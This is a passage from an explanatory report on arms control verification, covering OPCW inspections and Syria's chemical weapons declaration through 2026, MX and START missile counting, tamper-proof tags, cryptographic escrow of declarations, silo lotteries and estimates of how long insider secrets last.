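A full count of the old stock would also not show whether Iran had produced more since June 2025. To determine that, inspectors would have to account for the lower-enriched uranium as well, which a secret plant could use as feed, and see the plant at Isfahan. To estimate the number of centrifuges, they would need records of parts and materials going back to 2021, most of which Iran keeps. The IAEA also had unanswered questions from before the war about undeclared uranium elsewhere in the country. It has told its Board that it cannot give credible assurance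 on undeclared material until Iran applies the Additional Protocol again.

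## How chemical inspectors test a declaration: Syria from 2013 to 2026

The OPCW has never had a reliable total for Syria's chemical weapons, whereas inspectors in Iran know roughly how much uranium they are looking for. Syria gave the organization a list in 2013, foreign teams destroyed the chemicals on that list, and inspectors have spent the years since trying to find out what Syria left off.

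### Why chemical stocks are harder to bound than plutonium

Making plutonium requires a reactor, so inspectors know where to start counting, but making chemical weapons requires no comparable facility. The ingredients, called precursors, are often also used to make pesticides, plastics, flame retardants or ink. Chlorine, which Syrian helicopters dropped on towns during the civil war, also disinfects drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore defines these weapons partly by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that fit that use.

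This makes a material balance far less useful. If a factory uses 10,000 tonnes of a precursor a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 100 tonnes could go missing within the measurement error, which is much more than a massacre requires. The attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, on 21 August 2013 killed an estimated 1,400 people with sarin, a nerve agent. It involved at least ten rockets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and UN investigators calculated that the larger type they examined held about 56 litres. Ten rockets of that type would carry a little over half a tonne.

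The plants are also hard to recognise. Making nerve agents takes corrosion-resistant pipes and strong ventilation, but many legitimate chemical works have both, and satellite images don't show what is in the pipes. Sarin breaks down quickly in damp surroundings, but some of its breakdown products can survive in soil or concrete for years. A sample from the right spot may therefore show that someone made or handled sarin, though not how much. A chemical plant has nothing like the graphite in a reactor, which inspectors can use to estimate how much the reactor has produced over its lifetime.

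### Two kinds of inspection

Under the Convention, states must declare any chemical weapons and the places that made or stored them, then destroy them under inspection. They must also declare industrial plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. The lists, called schedules, range from warfare agents with almost no civilian use to chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors visit these plants routinely to check that production matches the declaration and that nobody is making warfare agents. About 5,000 industrial sites are open to such visits, and the OPCW makes around 240 in a normal year. At that rate, visiting every site once would take about 20 years, though inspectors go to the riskier plants more often.

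Routine inspectors have no right to enter a place that the state has not declared. However, the Convention allows any member state to demand a challenge inspection at any place in another member state, declared or not. As written, this power is much stronger than the IAEA's power of special inspection.

### A challenge inspection from start to finish

If a government suspects that its neighbour is filling shells with nerve agent in a workshop on a missile base, it sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The government must explain its concern, cite the part of the Convention at issue, and mark the site on a map.

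The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 states) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The inspection goes ahead if the Council is divided, whereas IAEA inspectors cannot go in if the IAEA Board is divided.

The remaining deadlines run from the team's arrival at the host's airport or border post:

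| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host brings the team to the site, and inspectors start watching the exits |
| 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |
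| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless both sides agree to extend it |

The perimeter is the boundary of the area the team may inspect. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must include the whole original area, so the host can't exclude the workshop. If the two sides can't agree within three days at the site, the host's version stands. During the negotiation, the inspectors can check departing trucks, but not people or private cars, and take air and soil samples from a strip just outside the fence.

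The host therefore has up to five days between learning which site the team will inspect and letting the inspectors in. That is long enough to scrub down a workshop. Removing several hundred shells is riskier, but there may be no inspectors at the gates for the first two days.

Once the team is inside, the host can use managed access, which protects unrelated secrets while letting the inspectors answer their question. At the missile base, it could clear papers from desks, log off computers and cover guidance systems. It could insist that the inspectors' instruments show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that a sample would not reveal the recipe for a secret rocket fuel. If the base had 40 similar bunkers, the host could ask the inspectors to choose ten instead of opening them all. If only one bunker held evidence of a violation, the inspectors would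 have a three-in-four chance of missing it, but the host could not know in advance which ten they would pick.

A host that keeps inspectors out of a room must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing prohibited happens there. It might let one inspector look in from the doorway or let the team swab the ventilation duct.

Inspectors analyse samples on site where they can and send others to at least two outside laboratories that have passed the OPCW's tests. They give preliminary findings within 72 hours of returning to base and a final report within 30 days of the inspection. The report must also describe how much access the host allowed, so that any obstruction is recorded. The Council then considers whether the host broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

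### Why governments have left it unused

No government has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect. The OPCW and its members have only rehearsed them.

The threat of inspection at any workshop did not deter Syria, which concealed weapons from the start of its membership, and no state formally requested a challenge inspection there. The threat may deter some other states from cheating, which would leave no reason to send inspectors to them.

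Governments also have easier options than a formal challenge, such as asking another member privately for an explanation. For Syria, the Council decided in September 2013 that any member could name a suspected site, and that inspectors would visit unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or the parties settled the matter by consultation. A formal challenge would have added little. But Britain had no such arrangement with Russia in 2018, when it accused Moscow of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the substance, but not to inspect a Russian laboratory.

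Fear of finding nothing is probably the main reason. Suppose the accusing government is 80 per cent sure of its case, and a guilty host can clean up well enough to escape detection half the time. Inspectors would then find nothing in 60 per cent of cases: the 20 per cent in which the host was innocent and the 40 per cent in which it was guilty but had cleaned up. After an empty inspection the accuser should still be two-thirds sure, but the host would have an official report containing no evidence against it. The accuser would also have revealed what it knew, as the IAEA did at Dair Alzour.

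### What Syria declared

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, three weeks after the Ghouta attack, under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated to avert American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and eventually listed 26 locations and 27 production facilities. Ships took the last declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014, and specialists destroyed them on an American vessel and at plants abroad. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities.

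Kimball (2026) writes in *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* that the operation removed 1,308 tonnes and disposed of the "vast majority" of the arsenal. That is probably right, but nobody can calculate the share without knowing the total. If Syria had kept back an amount equal to 1 per cent of what it gave up, it would have had 13 tonnes, enough to fill roughly 200 Ghouta rockets.

### Interviews, samples and paper

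In 2014 the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to address the gaps in Syria's declaration. Its members interviewed Syrian officials and scientists, visited sites, took samples and asked for original records. They then compared the results with one another and with the declaration. If a scientist described testing a warhead, for example, the team could ask for the test logs and check whether the amount of agent fired matched the amount Syria said it had used up.

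Some samples contained traces of nerve agents from places where Syria had not declared any work on them. In 2020 the OPCW concluded that Syria had made nerve agents, or loaded them into weapons, at a site that Syria said it had never used for either. In 2021 it reported finding a pure chemical warfare agent in large containers at another declared site. Agent stored in large containers is harder to explain than a trace on a wall, which might come from an old experiment or contaminated equipment.

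The team also could not confirm what had happened to some 2,000 aerial bombs designed for chemical agents, which Syria said it had converted to carry ordinary explosives. Documentation might have settled the matter, but Syria said it had few records.

Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times as the team raised these questions. Each amendment confirmed that the previous version had been incomplete but gave the team no reason to think the new one was complete.

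Inspectors had recorded 26 outstanding issues since 2014 and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's monthly report for May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify.

The strongest evidence against Syria's declaration came from attacks during the war. In spring 2017, more than a year after specialists had destroyed the last of the declared chemicals, Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, so Syria had either kept some back or made more. Investigators found that impurities in the Khan Shaykhun sarin matched the precursor Syria had handed over in 2014, which suggests that both came from the same production process. Syria denied using any chemical weapons.

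### Ten years of monthly reports

The OPCW has had to report on Syria every month since 2013. By November 2020 it had issued 86 reports and held more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials without resolving all the questions, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020).

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks of March 2017, and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its right to vote, a penalty they had never used before. The suspension had no visible effect. The Syrian government was fighting a civil war with Russian support and did not need its vote. For long periods it also refused a visa to the assessment team's lead expert, which held up further talks.

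In 2021 Syria reported that an Israeli air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to an attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had examined the cylinders months earlier at a different site and told Syria not to move them.

By June 2024 the OPCW had issued its 129th monthly report on Syria. Raed al-Saleh, now a Syrian minister, said in November 2026 that Syria's chemical weapons file had been close to a dead end in 2024, according to the state news agency SANA.

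### Inspectors return

After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government promised full cooperation, and OPCW teams began visiting sites again in March 2025. They had information that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the chemical programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. Some of these may turn out to have had no role. If all of them were involved, Assad's government had declared only about a fifth of the programme's sites.

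By January 2026 the teams had visited 19 locations, only four of them on the old list, according to UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*. By May they had visited more than 20, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons scientists several times. They had not yet visited about five in six of the known and suspected locations.

Danger caused some of the delay. The Convention makes the host responsible for safe access, but the roads to many Syrian sites cross mined land. OPCW (2025) cites the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity, which counted more than 900 people killed or injured by unexploded ordnance in the six months after Assad fell. In March 2026 the inspectors had to leave Syria because of the new war in Iran, and resumed their visits only after security improved that spring.

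Laboratory work was slow too. In August 2025 a team took samples from decaying barrels that had been buried. The samples contained a warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and the OPCW gave Syria the results in January 2026. That month inspectors took four more samples from the barrels. These contained a second agent, and Syria received the results in May.

That same month, a team visited several undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta.

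Syria then corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the newly found munitions in June, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which SANA says were among the weapons found in May. This was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons they had verified in Syria since 2014.

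Eyon (2026) reports in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. The Council did not find that Syria's declaration was complete. The original rule had required Syria to first carry out all the measures demanded in 2020, and as of May it had completed none of them. Members had changed the rule in November 2025 so that the Council could reward progress.

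Inspectors were still making finds in November 2026. On 24 November, Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new head, told its members that a team had that month found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. By then Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, up from about 60,000 in June. The OPCW's 158th monthly report came out the same day with a new title. CBW Events, a catalogue of documents on chemical and biological weapons, records the title as referring to the elimination of "any Remnants of the Assad-Era" programme.

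### Which doubts were right

Inspectors had suspected since 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the finds of 2026 showed that they were right. They had warned about omissions like the hidden bombs and the newly declared production and storage facilities. Fernando Arias, who led the OPCW until mid-2026, said in May that the finds confirmed its repeated assessment that Assad's government had withheld information.

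Russia disputes this. Its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council that the OPCW had dragged the matter out for more than a decade and that Russia had "reasonable doubts" about its findings against the former government, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). Syria's present rulers have an interest in blaming their predecessors, but OPCW investigators had identified the type of bomb used at Ltamenah by April 2020, when those rulers controlled neither Damascus nor its archives. The bombs of the same type in the former government's stores are therefore hard to dismiss as an invention of 2026, though they don't show who ordered any particular attack.

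Most of the roughly 2,000 bombs are still unaccounted for after 42 were found, and nobody has published an estimate of how much agent Syria kept or made after 2013. The declaration was incomplete, but some of the 19 open issues may come from poor records or from scientists who misled their own superiors, rather than from concealed weapons. Iraq's unexplained chemical stocks turned out to be mostly a problem of this kind. The OPCW has decided to start again with a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions, which would in effect give Syria a new baseline (OPCW, 2026).

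That inventory will be incomplete. After Assad fell, Israel bombed what its foreign minister called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities", and inspectors can't easily establish what the destroyed buildings held. Assad's officials also hid or destroyed records. According to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

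Inspectors would probably still be asking for the bombs if Syria's government had not changed. Under Assad they could show that the declaration was false, largely from samples taken at places he let them visit, much as the IAEA had done in North Korea, but in ten years they did not find the hidden munitions. They found them in 14 months with the help of a new government that opened military sites, released archives and produced witnesses. Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Arab News that sanctions and air strikes had never forced the weapons into the open, but "a change of government did". He thinks the new leaders cooperate because it brings them relief from sanctions and a way back into diplomacy, so their help may depend on those rewards continuing.

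Even a cooperative government can lose track of what it finds. Syria told the OPCW about a site near Aleppo that held 75 undeclared cylinders. By the time of the report on the inspectors' January 2026 visit, the cylinders had disappeared and the army had opened an investigation. In May the OPCW was still waiting for the findings.

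## Counting weapons whose positions stay secret

Syria hid its bombs because the Convention banned them. States with nuclear weapons also hide missiles that their treaties allow in order to protect them from attack, but they must still let the other side count them.

### One missile, 23 shelters

By the late 1970s American planners feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy American ones in their silos. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 of the new MX missiles among some 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwest, or 23 shelters per missile. A 1980s film held by Oddball Films describes each missile as confined to its own road network, with the shelters more than a mile apart so that one warhead could not destroy two.

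OTA's *MX Missile Basing*, a study by the technology advisers to the US Congress, describes an attack with 4,000 warheads, each with an 85 per cent chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. The attack would destroy 3,400 of the 4,600 shelters, and the remaining 1,200 would hold about 52 missiles in total. If the attacker knew where the 200 missiles were, it could aim two warheads at each, using only 400, and leave about five missiles.

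The plan therefore depended on keeping the positions secret. A transporter would visit every shelter in a cluster and either leave the missile or pretend to. Each empty shelter would hold a decoy that weighed the same as the missile. The decoys and dummy equipment also had to imitate the missile's magnetism and the 10 to 20 kilowatts its shelter would use. OTA warned that one overlooked difference could expose the whole force, and that the United States might never learn of the exposure.

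The shelters also had ports in their roofs so that Soviet satellites could see inside, according to *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from the US defence information centre DSIAC. A decoy only had to fool instruments outside a closed shelter, so it did not need to look like a missile from above.

If the United States opened all 23 shelters in a cluster, satellite images would show one missile and 22 decoys. The Soviet Union would get an exact count but would also learn the missile's position. Opening only the 22 shelters without a missile would not help, because the missile would have to be in the last one. After any full count, the United States would need to close the ports and shuffle the missile before anyone could use the information. It could limit the risk by opening a few clusters at a time. At four a week, the Soviet Union could count all 200 missiles in 50 weeks while knowing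 the positions of only four, or 2 per cent, at any one time.

Opening fewer shelters would have been worse for both sides. Suppose the United States had hidden a second missile in a cluster of 23 shelters, and the Soviet Union could choose 11 to open. The Soviet Union would have to see both missiles to prove the violation, and it would have a 22 per cent chance of doing so. In an honest cluster, opening 11 shelters would reveal the position of the one legal missile 48 per cent of the time.

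Congress's auditors at GAO judged in *The MX Weapon System* (1981) that the main verification method should prevent the United States from adding missiles undetected. They thought some of the extra verification features might be unnecessary.

The two governments disagreed about what counted as a launcher. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which they signed but never ratified, banned new fixed launchers for long-range missiles. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the OTA study, describes the Soviet position that every shelter was a fixed launcher. The United States replied that a shelter could not fire anything without the separate launcher that travelled with the missile and carried its power supply and communications. The plan added 200 launchers by the American definition and 4,600 by the Soviet one, which was nearly twice the 2,400 missiles and bombers that SALT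 II initially allowed each side in total. Better satellites could not have settled this disagreement, because it was about a definition. President Reagan rejected the shelter plan in October 1981, before anyone had tried the count.

### Watching the factory gate

The Soviet Union hid some of its missiles by putting them on trucks. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 1,100 warheads on mobile long-range missiles. To verify that limit, the United States needed to count missiles that could be on almost any forest road.

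Every new missile had to leave the factory, so American inspectors lived beside the assembly plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The plant was fenced, and any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to use one gate, where inspectors had scales and other measuring equipment. Woolf explains that satellites had given only a rough count because they could not watch constantly or reliably tell which vehicles carried missiles. Although the United States never deployed a mobile long-range missile, it opened one of its own missile plants to the same monitoring to persuade the Soviet Union to accept it.

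The gate supplied one part of a balance like the one for plutonium:

missiles now = starting stock + missiles leaving the factory − missiles destroyed − missiles fired in tests

If a state began with 300 missiles, sent 120 new ones out through the factory gate, destroyed 40 and fired 10, it should have 370. Missiles are much easier to count than plutonium, because plutonium sticks to pipes. But inspectors at the gate could not count the missiles that had left before they arrived, and Woolf notes that the United States was unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built.

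START also restricted where the missiles could go. Mobile launchers had to be based in declared areas of at most 5 square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. For exercises they could disperse over an area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than North Korea. The country holding the exercise had to announce it within 18 hours of its start and announce its end within eight hours. Inspectors could then visit the base and check the serial numbers of the returning missiles. The United States could therefore count the launchers at their bases in peacetime, while Russia could still scatter them in a crisis.

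A country could still hide an extra missile in a barn, but it could not easily bring the missile to a declared base for maintenance or training, because inspectors might find it there with the wrong serial number. START also capped spare mobile missiles at 250 and spare launchers at 110 to limit how quickly either side could expand its force.

American inspectors left Votkinsk in December 2009, as START expired. Under its successor, New START, Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory, and neither side had to announce exercises. Critics objected that the United States had lost its independent count. American officials answered that they had 15 years of records and that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. One inspector recalled that months could pass at Votkinsk without a missile to inspect.

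### How many warheads a missile counts for

Counting missiles does not give the number of warheads, because one missile can carry several. START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and counted every missile of that type as carrying that number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. If a country had ten missiles of a type assigned ten warheads, and five carried ten while the other five carried six, the count would be 100 under START and 80 under New START.

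Each treaty's counting rule determined what inspectors needed to see. Under START, they checked only that a missile carried no more than its assigned number of warheads, and the host could cover the missile's whole front end as long as inspectors could still confirm this. Under New START, inspectors needed the exact number, so the host had to cover each warhead separately, which let them count the warheads without seeing the design.

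New START allowed 10 inspections a year at operating bases, and inspectors could choose one missile to check on each inspection. If Russia had put extra warheads on 40 of 400 missiles, and inspectors had chosen their ten missiles at random from the whole force, they would have had a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 in a year. With extra warheads on only four missiles, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it could carry many more, and did not try to count bomber weapons exactly.

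### Tags

Inspectors who see 12 missiles at a base learn very little about whether a state has exceeded a limit of 500. In *Using tags to monitor numerical limits in arms control agreements* (1989), Fetter and Garwin proposed giving the state 500 tags, one for each missile it was allowed. This would turn the limit on numbers into a ban on untagged missiles, so inspectors could prove a violation by finding one untagged missile anywhere, without counting the rest. Some proposals for registering AI chips use a similar idea.

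Suppose the state keeps 50 illegal missiles among the 500 legal ones, and inspectors check 20 at random. They have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one without a tag. Tags therefore make it risky to keep extra missiles alongside legal ones, but they don't help inspectors find any that the state keeps elsewhere.

The state's best way to cheat is to copy 50 of the tags. Every missile then has a tag, and inspectors can prove a violation only by finding the same tag twice. With 20 checks, their chance of doing so is about 6 per cent. They would also have to check different bases at the same time, because otherwise the state could say that the two sightings were of one missile that had moved.

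Woolf reports that critics objected to the serial numbers in New START because Russia supplied the list itself, so the United States could not confirm that each number belonged to only one missile. A good tag needs a feature that even its maker cannot reproduce. One American design set thousands of tiny reflective crystals in clear plastic, where they settled at random. Inspectors photographed the pattern of reflections under lights from several angles and compared it with the original record.

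A state could also move a genuine tag from a legal missile to an extra one shortly before an inspection. The tag therefore has to break when someone removes it, and it has to be on a part that the state can't easily transfer. Otherwise engineers could unbolt a tagged panel and fit it to the extra missile.

Both sides would need to inspect the tags before using them. The host would worry that a tag might contain a transmitter that revealed the missile's position, and a passive piece of plastic is easier to trust than an electronic device. The treaty would also need rules for reporting and replacing lost or damaged tags, since a tag that fell off on a rough road would leave an innocent state with an untagged missile for inspectors to find.

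### Sealed declarations

A state may be willing to make a full declaration but not to let its enemy read it yet. Under earlier American proposals, North Korea would have listed all its nuclear weapons and sites at the start, which would have given the United States a list of targets if the talks collapsed. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose that North Korea commit to the whole list and reveal it one site at a time. Glaser and Philippe had explored the idea for warhead inventories in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

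The method uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any message into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The hash is easy to calculate, but it is not feasible to work backwards from it to the message or to find two messages with the same hash.

Take a small country with five warheads. It divides its map into eight squares and puts one warhead in each of squares 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. It then writes eight records, such as "Square 4: one warhead, serial number 0317" and "Square 3: empty", and adds a long random number to each. It hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs until one is left:

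| Stage | Results |
|---|---|
| Hash each record | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Hash them in pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Hash those in pairs | h1234, h5678 |
| Hash the last two | R |

The country publishes only R. When inspectors choose square 4, the country gives them the record for that square, including its random number, along with h3, h12 and h5678. The inspectors hash the record to get h4, combine h4 with h3 to get h34, combine h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combine h1234 with h5678. If the result is R, the record was in the original declaration. They then go to square 4 and look for warhead 0317.

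The inspectors have learned nothing about the other seven squares. Without the random numbers, they could hash the words "Square 3: empty", compare the result with h3, and find out whether that square was empty.

The country also can't alter a record later without being detected. Changing the record for square 4 to "empty" would change h4 and every result that depends on it, including R. To cheat, the country would need two different records with the same hash. With a modern 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by trial would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. A flaw in the hash function could reduce that number, as happened with the older SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose a function and combining them so that the result is secure if either function is.

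Suppose the country has a sixth warhead in square 6 and has recorded that square as empty. It can open the records for the other five warheads, and every one will match R and what inspectors find on the ground. Hashing a record does not check whether it is true. The escrow fixes what the country declared on the first day, but it contains no information about a warhead the country never entered.

Sealing the records makes a false entry harder to correct later. Suppose a country hides a warhead in square 6 and records the square as "empty". If the United States suspects that square, it can give the coordinates and ask the country to open the record. If the record listed a warhead, inspectors could wait for their scheduled visit. Because it lists the square as empty, the proposal calls for a special inspection, and the country cannot claim that it was about to declare the site. Philippe and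 colleagues argue that this risk gives a state good reason to make a complete declaration from the start. But someone still has to suspect the right square, and the state has to let the inspectors in, which North Korea refused to do in 1993.

Random checks of supposedly empty squares would achieve little in a real country. The grid proposed for North Korea has 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and is expected to contain only 100 to 200 sites. If one site were hidden, inspectors searching 100 supposedly empty squares at random would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. The scheme also requires a freeze on movement between sites, because otherwise the records would be out of date by the time they were opened.

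### Choosing a silo by lottery

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) combines a sealed list with the MX plan's idea of opening shelters for inspection. In its example, a state with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. The state publishes the locations of all 300, makes a secret list of 200 empty ones, and publishes a hash of each entry. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, determines which entry is checked. The state then reveals which silo the entry refers to and opens its lid so that commercial satellite images can show whether it is empty.

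Looking down a deep silo from orbit is difficult, but it may not be necessary. Missiles and their warheads need a controlled environment, so a silo left open to the rain for days is probably empty. The state could also livestream the opening and paint a pattern beside the silo, which satellites could photograph later to confirm where the video was made. Even after repeating the demonstration for ten years, the state would have revealed only a small share of its empty silos.

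If the state had 150 missiles instead of 100, it would have only 150 empty silos, so 50 of the 200 entries on its list would have to be false. Each draw would have a 25 per cent chance of picking a false entry, and after four draws the chance of exposure would be 68 per cent. The state could remove the extra missiles before each demonstration and put them back afterwards, but Patton and Podvig think that 100 such operations every six months would probably be noticed.

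The proposal is to draw the silo one day before the demonstration, so that the state has no time to empty it. But a day may be too long, because by the proposal's own estimates, removing the warheads would take at least several hours and removing the missile several more, which could fit into a day. A shorter gap would be safer, or satellites could watch the silo from the moment of the draw.

A state could cheat more safely by listing 50 of its empty silos twice, since every entry would then lead to a silo that really was empty. To guard against this, the proposal calls for drawing two entries each time and revealing both before choosing one silo to open. This is a weak defence, because the chance that both entries name the same silo is only about one in 400 in each draw, or 5 per cent over ten years. If the state had to keep the same list throughout and revealed 40 different entries, the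 chance that two of them named the same silo would be about 89 per cent, but the proposal lets it make a new list whenever it wants.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a newer cryptographic technique, might close this gap. They let someone show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, so a state could in principle prove that all 200 entries were different. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses such proofs to track individual warheads and check their numbers against treaty limits. The proof would still apply only to the records, so it would not detect a warhead that had no record.

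### Checking that nothing is there

Confirming that a container holds no warhead is easier than confirming that it holds one. To identify a real warhead, inspectors need measurements that could reveal its design, so the owner will want to restrict them, but an empty container has no design to protect. Plutonium also emits neutrons that pass through most packaging, and New START inspectors could use neutron detectors to check objects the host declared non-nuclear.

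If a treaty allows warheads only at certain declared sites, inspectors can check that there are none elsewhere without opening the declared bunkers. In March 2023 UNIDIR, working with the Swiss armed forces and several research groups, rehearsed such an inspection at a former air-defence missile base in Menzingen, Switzerland. The participants studied the base in satellite images, then tested procedures for inspecting it and for confirming with radiation detectors that containers held no nuclear weapons. The exercise showed that fairly simple equipment was enough to carry out the inspection, but it did not test whether inspectors could detect deliberate deception by the host. Highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons, and heavy shielding can block radiation from both uranium and plutonium, so inspectors also need to look for shielding.

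Satellites could help show that warheads had stayed in a bunker. Patton and Podvig suggest that a state put concrete blocks with metal reflectors in front of the doors. Radar satellites can measure very small movements of the reflectors, even through cloud, so moving the blocks to open a door might leave a detectable change. They propose testing this by moving objects between two satellite passes and trying to put them back exactly where they were.

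Podvig's deferred verification postpones the hardest measurements until they are no longer sensitive. Suppose a state declares 20 tonnes of plutonium, with 8 tonnes in civilian stores and 12 in its weapons complex. Inspectors measure the 8 tonnes now and stay out of the weapons complex, but they measure everything that leaves it. As the state dismantles its weapons, it can release the plutonium in shapes that reveal nothing about the weapons' design. When the complex is empty, inspectors should have measured 12 tonnes coming out.

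The state therefore has to make a declaration now that inspectors will eventually test, perhaps decades from now. If only 11 tonnes come out, they will know that the declaration was wrong or that some material was lost. The figures would still balance, however, if the state had kept a further tonne in an undeclared store from the beginning.

### After New START

On-site inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. Both governments said they would keep to its limits, but they stopped exchanging the data needed to check compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues reported in April 2026 that nothing had replaced it.

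| Practice | Status after New START |
|---|---|
| Satellites and other national technical means | Still in use |
| Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate | Ended in 2009 |
| Inspections of missiles and warheads | None since 2020 |
| Exchange of data under the treaty | Stopped in 2023 |
| Tags that resist copying | Never part of START or New START |
| Sealed declarations and silo lotteries | Proposals |

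The old records are still useful because many of the same missiles remain in service, but they become less reliable as each side builds new ones. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Each of the roughly 400 American missiles in silos carries one warhead and could carry up to three. Adding two more to each would increase the number of deployed warheads by about 800 without changing how the silos look from above.

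Patton and Podvig suggest that either government could resume publishing its treaty totals without waiting for the other. They also think China could use the silo lottery, since independent experts estimate that it has loaded only about 30 of some 350 new silos. The lottery would help limit fears about the other 320, but it would not show how many warheads were on the 30 missiles. Inspectors could establish that only by going to the silos and counting.

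## Insiders, interviews and intelligence

The crew that loads a missile knows how many warheads it carries, and every secret plant has people who built it, guard it and pay its bills. What these insiders know can come out in three ways. Some may become whistleblowers. Others may try to keep the secret in interviews but still contradict each other or the records. Intelligence services can also recruit informers, intercept messages and break into computers, all without the inspected state's consent.

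An insider can tell inspectors about a site missing from their list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes that the IAEA's early safeguards missed undeclared sites, but that each of the weapons programmes behind them was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that N people know a secret, and each has the same chance p of disclosing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one discloses it within t years is

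detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in any year, one known to 300 people has a 59 per cent chance of coming out within three years. If only 30 people know, the chance is about 9 per cent.

The 0.1 per cent is an invented figure, and it may be far too high. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He counted everyone who could conceivably have known, including all 30,000 of the security agency's staff, so his estimates of 0.0004 to 0.0245 per cent a year are lower bounds. The table shows what the formula above gives with these estimates for a secret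 kept for three years.

| Yearly chance per person | 30 people | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (invented) | 9% | 59% | Over 99% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 2% | 20% | 89% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which biases his estimates of the leak rate upwards. He thinks his generous counts of the people who knew each secret more than make up for this, but nobody can check that against secrets that never leaked.

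Grimes's original paper also had the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died. His *Correction* (2016) fixed the equation so that the chance only rises or levels off, since nobody can take back a disclosure. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk as the number of people changes. A project with 30 people in its first year, 100 in its second and 300 in its third accumulates 430 person-years. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak over the three years is 35 per cent.

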